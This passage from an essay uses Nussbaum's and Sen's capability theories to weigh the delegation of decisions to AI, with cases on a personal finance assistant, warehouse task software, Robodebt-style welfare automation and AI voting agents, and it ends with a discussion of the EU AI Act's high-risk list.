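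Sen is in one way more open to delegation than Nussbaum. He holds that people can have effective power without control, so a system that reliably got them what they would have chosen could increase their freedom, as the companion at the hospital did for the unconscious man. But the same result can be worse if they were not asked, as with Natasha's evening out.

The best-known application of Sen's ideas to AI is *A Matter of Choice*, the United Nations Development Programme's *Human Development Report 2025*, part of the series Haq started in 1990. It mainly argues that AI's effect on people's lives depends on what societies decide to do with it. One of its recommendations is an economy in which AI works alongside people instead of competing with them. In a survey by the programme, half the respondents thought their jobs could be automated, while six in ten expected AI to have a good effect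 on employment.

Sen would not treat the six in ten in the survey as permission for a government to go ahead, because the respondents have not heard one another's reasons, and expecting something is different from consenting to it. A textile worker, for example, may expect AI to create plenty of jobs in her country and still object to the system her own factory is about to install.

### An assistant that plans a career and a budget

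Suppose a thirty-year-old nurse gives an AI assistant access to her email and bank account. It pays her bills, invests her savings, picks her training courses and applies for jobs. After five years she has no debts and a higher salary than she expected.

Handing her planning to the AI affects her practical reason and the property and employment clauses of the tenth capability. She chose to do so, and nobody else loses anything. She can close the account tomorrow, but she cannot undo the mortgage or recover the years she spent training as a specialist. People cannot undo such effects of their own decisions either, so reversibility must mean that she can take over the planning, not that she can undo its past effects.

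Her ability to plan depends on how the arrangement works. If the assistant presents three possible plans each January and tells her how much money and how many evenings each would take, she practises choosing between ways of living. If she only gets a monthly message saying that everything is in order, she may end up like the widow whose son runs her affairs. Nussbaum would still let her choose the monthly message. The government owes her a decent education, a right to move her records to another assistant or keep them herself on paper, and protection against penalties for leaving.

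In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) draw on Nussbaum and Sen to argue that an AI system really benefits someone only if it helps her advance her life plans and well-being while respecting her basic rights. They contrast this with failures such as paternalism, coercion, deception, exploitation and domination.

Of these, a contented customer is least likely to notice domination. If the company can change the assistant's advice or double its price whenever it likes, the nurse depends on the company's goodwill, as Vasanti depended on her brothers'. By the standard of capability security, the nurse's position is poor even if the company never abuses this power.

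Sen would look at whose aims the assistant pursues. If the nurse, like the doctor in his example, wants to work in a very poor country, an assistant designed to maximize her lifetime income will never recommend the move, and may fill her calendar with courses that make it less likely. This increases her well-being freedom but reduces her agency freedom. An assistant that pursued her own aim could increase her agency freedom by finding a charity to pay for the flight, even if she did none of the paperwork.

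Nussbaum cares whether the nurse can still review and change the plan, whereas for Sen a plan that carries out what the nurse would want already has considerable value. The two views differ less over time, because a person who stops reflecting will gradually have fewer aims of her own for the assistant to carry out. Sen also wants people to test their values against other people's experience, and a million nurses who get their advice from the same source will have less varied experience to compare.

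Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, describes the nurse's situation as a dilemma. Without help, people may become so overwhelmed by complicated decisions that they lose their agency, but accepting help puts them under the influence of whoever arranges the options. A canteen that puts fruit at eye level nudges customers towards it, but they can easily choose something else. An assistant that arranged every important option in a person's life would have far more influence, and she could not see how it had arranged them. Koralus proposes that AI systems should question people as Socrates did and help them find their own answers.

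This would exercise the nurse's practical reason better than the monthly message, but it would be tiring after a night shift, when she wants to know which pension to take. A government that required all assistants to be Socratic would be requiring a functioning, which Nussbaum accepts mostly for children. Socratic assistants are better suited to schools, and the Turkish experiment in which pupils did better with hints than with answers gives some support for using them there. A questioner also steers the conversation by choosing the questions, so Koralus's proposal reduces the influence of the assistant's designer without removing it.

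### Software that directs warehouse workers

In some warehouses, a worker carries a scanner that shows her the next shelf, the item to take and how many seconds she has to take it. She makes almost no decisions during her shift, and the software records every pause.

In a column for Mint, the economist Daron Acemoglu quotes Pope Leo XIV's complaint that AI often "forces workers to adapt to the speed and demands of machines". Acemoglu thinks the pope should have gone further and criticized an industry that aims to copy human abilities and automate human tasks. The pope's complaint describes the scanner well, but the column is an opinion about where the industry is going and does not show how many warehouses work this way.

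The job fails Nussbaum's clause on work, which requires practical reason and mutual recognition, because the worker has nothing to decide and no time to talk. It would also fail under a foreman with a stopwatch, but software makes it worse in practice. A foreman cannot watch five hundred people every second, and one who notices a worker limping may let her slow down.

The objection is not quite decisive, because the capability belongs to the worker and not to the job. Suppose a student turns down a bakery job in which she would have planned the day's work with two colleagues, and takes the warehouse job for a summer because it pays well and she likes not having to think. She has the capability to work as a human being but isn't using it. Nussbaum allows people to choose not to vote or eat, and has no obvious reason to forbid the student's choice. Her verdict therefore depends on what other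 work each person could get. The software puts people below the threshold in a town where the warehouse is the only large employer.

Sen would first ask who decided to install the software. If the managers did so without talking to the workers, he would object to the handover. But suppose a hundred workers discuss it for a month through their union, and seventy vote to accept it in exchange for a four-day week. They have weighed one capability against another, and free time is a real gain for parents with small children. Sen could respect that decision. Nussbaum would consider all hundred workers, including the thirty who voted against it. If none of them could find other decent work, the vote only let them choose between two capabilities when they were owed both.

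Public decisions about this have so far been modest. In 2021 California passed a law that requires large warehouses to tell workers their quotas and forbids quotas that keep them from taking breaks or using the toilet. Sen could see this as a society protecting the capabilities it considers most urgent now and adding others later. By Nussbaum's standard, the law protects workers' health but does not improve their practical reason.

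### Automated decisions on welfare benefits

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to find people it had supposedly overpaid. The system used simple arithmetic, not AI in the modern sense, but it shows what can go wrong when a calculation replaces an official.

The system compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. Suppose a shop assistant earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and then claimed benefits for the remaining thirteen fortnights, truthfully reporting that she earned nothing. The system averaged the A$26,000 in her tax record over all 26 fortnights, giving A$1,000 for each, including those when she was out of work. It therefore treated her as having hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she claimed benefits, and the government sent her a bill. To avoid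 paying, she had to find payslips that might be several years old.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found it was not legal. By then, the government had agreed to repay more than A$700 million.

Decisions about benefits affect people's health and shelter. They also affect practical reason, because people cannot plan a month without knowing whether the rent money will come. Nussbaum's definition of affiliation includes protection against humiliation, and an official letter that falsely accuses someone of cheating humiliates them. Robodebt fails Nussbaum's test on all of these capabilities, and the money it was supposed to save cannot count in its favour.

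A more accurate system could also fail. Suppose that out of 10,000 applicants, caseworkers wrongly turn down 500, but 400 of those win on appeal, leaving 100 without money they need. Software wrongly turns down only 300, but because nobody can explain the refusals, only 60 appeal successfully and 240 go without. The software makes fewer mistakes but leaves more people below the threshold.

The numbers could easily be the other way round, and then Nussbaum's test would favour the software. Human officials can be slow, prejudiced or rude, and many people never apply because they find the forms too difficult. One solution is to let software approve applications but require an official to make every refusal, because a wrong refusal can leave someone hungry. A wrong approval costs public money but deprives no one of an entitlement, unless it uses up the funds for other people's benefits.

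It is harder to say whether dignity requires a human being to hear a person's case. Nussbaum objects to institutions that never consult the people they look after, which suggests that claimants must be able to explain their circumstances to somebody. A chatbot might give them more time to explain than a tired clerk would. But a chatbot can't be fired if the explanation is ignored, so an official would at least have to answer for the result.

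Sen would reject Robodebt for lack of authority before considering its effects. Parliament had not approved the method, and the people who received the bills had no part in designing it. He could accept an automated system if a legislature openly debated it, heard from claimants and stated its purpose. He would also object to a correct refusal that nobody will explain, because fair process has value apart from the outcome. Nussbaum can object to such a refusal as a failure of respect, and the two views differ least on this case.

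### An AI that votes

The physicist César Hidalgo suggested in 2018 that each citizen could have a software agent, trained on her opinions, which would vote on bills in place of elected politicians. Citizens already leave almost all political decisions to representatives, who have to speak for thousands of people with conflicting views. The idea is attractive because an agent would represent only one person and could read every clause of every bill.

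A country could go further and let people's agents vote for them in general elections. Each citizen would still have one vote and could switch her agent off. A woman who lets her agent vote might seem to be in the same position as the Amish man who abstains.

Her case differs from the Amish man's in two ways. His abstention removes one vote, whereas her agent casts one, and other people have to live with the result. Control may also move to whoever designs the agents. Suppose that three million of a country's ten million voters rely on the same company's agent. If an update shifts one in twenty of their votes from one party to another, the gap between the parties changes by 300,000 votes, or three percentage points, which is enough to decide many elections. This could happen without anyone intending it, and no individual voter would notice.

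In Britain, a voter who cannot get to the polling station may appoint a proxy, but since 2023 nobody may act as proxy for more than four people. Someone who acted as proxy for a thousand voters would have far more than an equal share of control, even if they had all chosen him freely. By the same reasoning, a widely used AI agent that voted for its users would fail Nussbaum's requirement that political control stay equal. An agent could still explain the parties' programmes or help a blind voter mark her ballot without failing this requirement.

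A person who cannot form any political preference is a separate case, since Nussbaum would let a guardian vote on that person's behalf. Replacing the guardian with an AI would prevent a father, for example, from using his child's vote to serve his own interests. But it would again concentrate control, and a guardian at least knows the person.

Sen would reach the same conclusion for a different reason. Even if the agents predicted every vote perfectly and so left the election result unchanged, the way it came about would be worse. People form many of their political opinions by arguing about them, and someone who knows that she won't have to vote has less reason to listen to the argument. A society would also need public reasoning to decide to stop using the agents. So for Sen, voting is one of the few decisions that a community has strong reason not to hand over even after a thorough debate,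 because it could not easily hold that debate again.

The agents could do less harm if they voted only on minor bills, published their votes, and let each person correct her own agent's vote before it counted. That would be closer to having a hardworking representative. But voters can hold a politician to account in public, as the Athenians could after Solon's reform, whereas each person would have to argue with her agent alone.

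| Handover | Nussbaum's test | Sen's test | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant plans a career and a budget | Allowed if the person can review the plan and take it back | Allowed if it pursues her own aims, including costly ones | How much it matters that she does the reviewing |
| Software directs warehouse workers each minute | Fails wherever workers cannot get other decent work | Fails if managers impose it; workers might accept it after a real discussion | Whether a collective bargain can settle the matter |
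| Automated decisions on benefits | Allowed if nobody falls below a threshold and people can challenge a refusal | Allowed if the public authorized it, for a stated purpose, and the process is fair | Very little |
| AI casts a citizen's vote | Fails, because political control becomes unequal | Fails, because it weakens public reasoning | Only in the reasons |

### When a whole community agrees

The warehouse vote raises a larger question about a community that freely hands over a decision Nussbaum's list protects. Suppose a cooperative of 400 adults shares a farm and several workshops. They argue for a year about whether to let an AI system assign everyone's work. Women and men speak equally, and nobody owes anybody money. All 400 then vote in favour and agree to be bound by the assignments for ten years.

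Nussbaum can treat the cooperative like a convent if members can leave with a fair share of the property. If they cannot leave, she has to reject the agreement, even though it was unanimous, because the threshold for practical reason applies to each person at every moment. That includes the man who changes his mind in the second year and the girl who turns eighteen in the fourth and never voted.

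Sen might still object, even though the discussion met every condition he could set. His early paper *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) shows that agreement does not always settle the matter. In its example, two men called Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, to broaden his mind, and would rather read it himself than have it go unread.

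Suppose each man has the final say over his own reading. If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, Prude chooses that nobody reads it. If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, Lewd chooses to read it. But both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd. So each of the three outcomes is worse than one of the others, and no choice respects both the men's liberty and their unanimous preference. Sen concluded that someone who takes liberty seriously, even over one or two personal matters, cannot always follow what everybody prefers.

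A planning system that always followed unanimous preferences, which is a natural instruction to give it, would have to overrule somebody about his own reading in Sen's example. One reply to Sen was that the two men could sign a contract under which Prude reads the book and Lewd does not. Sen objected that somebody would have to check that Prude was reading it and not just turning the pages, and that a society which did this would hardly be liberal. In 1970 such checks would have been very expensive. Software that can track a warehouse worker every second would make them cheap, which strengthens his objection.

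Sen therefore has his own reason to let the man in the cooperative out of the agreement, if work is a personal matter as reading is. But he does not say which matters are personal, and work affects other people more than reading does. If the man leaves the dairy, somebody else has to milk the cows. Sen could say that the members must reopen the discussion, listen to the man and give him reasons, but that he has to accept the scheme if they still prefer it, whereas Nussbaum would say that he must be able to leave.

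Sen's answer seems fairer to the other 399, who planned their lives around the scheme, if the agreement is short and the people making it know what they are doing. Nussbaum's answer looks better over ten years, because by then nobody may remember how to assign the work without the system. The members would have to reopen the discussion without the knowledge that made the original one worthwhile. An exit would help even people who never use it, since members who can leave are harder to ignore. Sen has to care about that too if he wants the discussion to continue, so long dependence gives him a reason to move some way towards Nussbaum's view.

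### A list that legislators can amend

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lists uses of AI that it treats as high-risk. The list is a rare example of what Sen has in mind, since a legislature drew it up after public argument and left it open to change. It covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

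Three of the four cases are on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems, or close to it. The employment entry includes systems that monitor workers' performance or allocate tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits. The entry on essential services includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. The entry on democratic processes covers systems meant to influence how people vote, but the drafters do not seem to have considered systems that vote on people's behalf. The European Parliament added elections during the negotiations. It also proposed adding the largest social media platforms' recommender systems, but the proposal was rejected.

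The Act allows high-risk uses but attaches duties to them. Companies must manage the risks and design the system so that people can oversee it. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them, and anyone subject to an important decision can ask for an explanation. In the warehouse, none of this would satisfy Nussbaum, because the worker would know about the scanner but still have to obey it. It would not satisfy Sen either, because telling people about a decision does not let them take part in it.

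The European Commission may add uses to the list within the eight areas unless the Parliament or the member states object, but adding a new area requires new legislation. Before adding a use, the Commission must consider whether people can realistically opt out, whether they are in a weak position compared with the user of the system, and how easily anyone can correct or reverse the result. These criteria are very like Nussbaum's third question, although the legislators did not need her theory to arrive at them.

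The Commission may also remove a use if it no longer poses a significant risk and the overall level of protection does not fall. The list differs from Nussbaum's here, because she would let legislators decide how to protect practical reason at work but not whether to protect it. Sen can accept removal in principle, though he might point out that a decision by officials in Brussels that most warehouse workers will never hear about involves little public reasoning.

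The duties for the listed uses were to apply from August 2, 2026. In July an amending law postponed them to December 2, 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to August 2, 2028, as the National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). For Sen, a legislature may reasonably change the timing if it heard the people who have to wait as well as the companies that asked for more time. For Nussbaum, sixteen months is a long time to go without something one is owed. Claimants have some protection in the meantime, since European data protection law already restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have serious effects, and generally lets people ask for a human to review them.

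The nurse's AI assistant is not on the law's list. She chose it, she can stop using it, and in any single week it poses no significant risk to her. A law that covers particular decisions, such as refusing a loan or dismissing a worker, will not easily address a loss that comes from thousands of small, sensible ones. Legislators could add such assistants to the list, but most of the resulting duties would be of little use to her. A right to move her records elsewhere would help more, as would a yearly summary of what the assistant had decided and turned down on her behalf.
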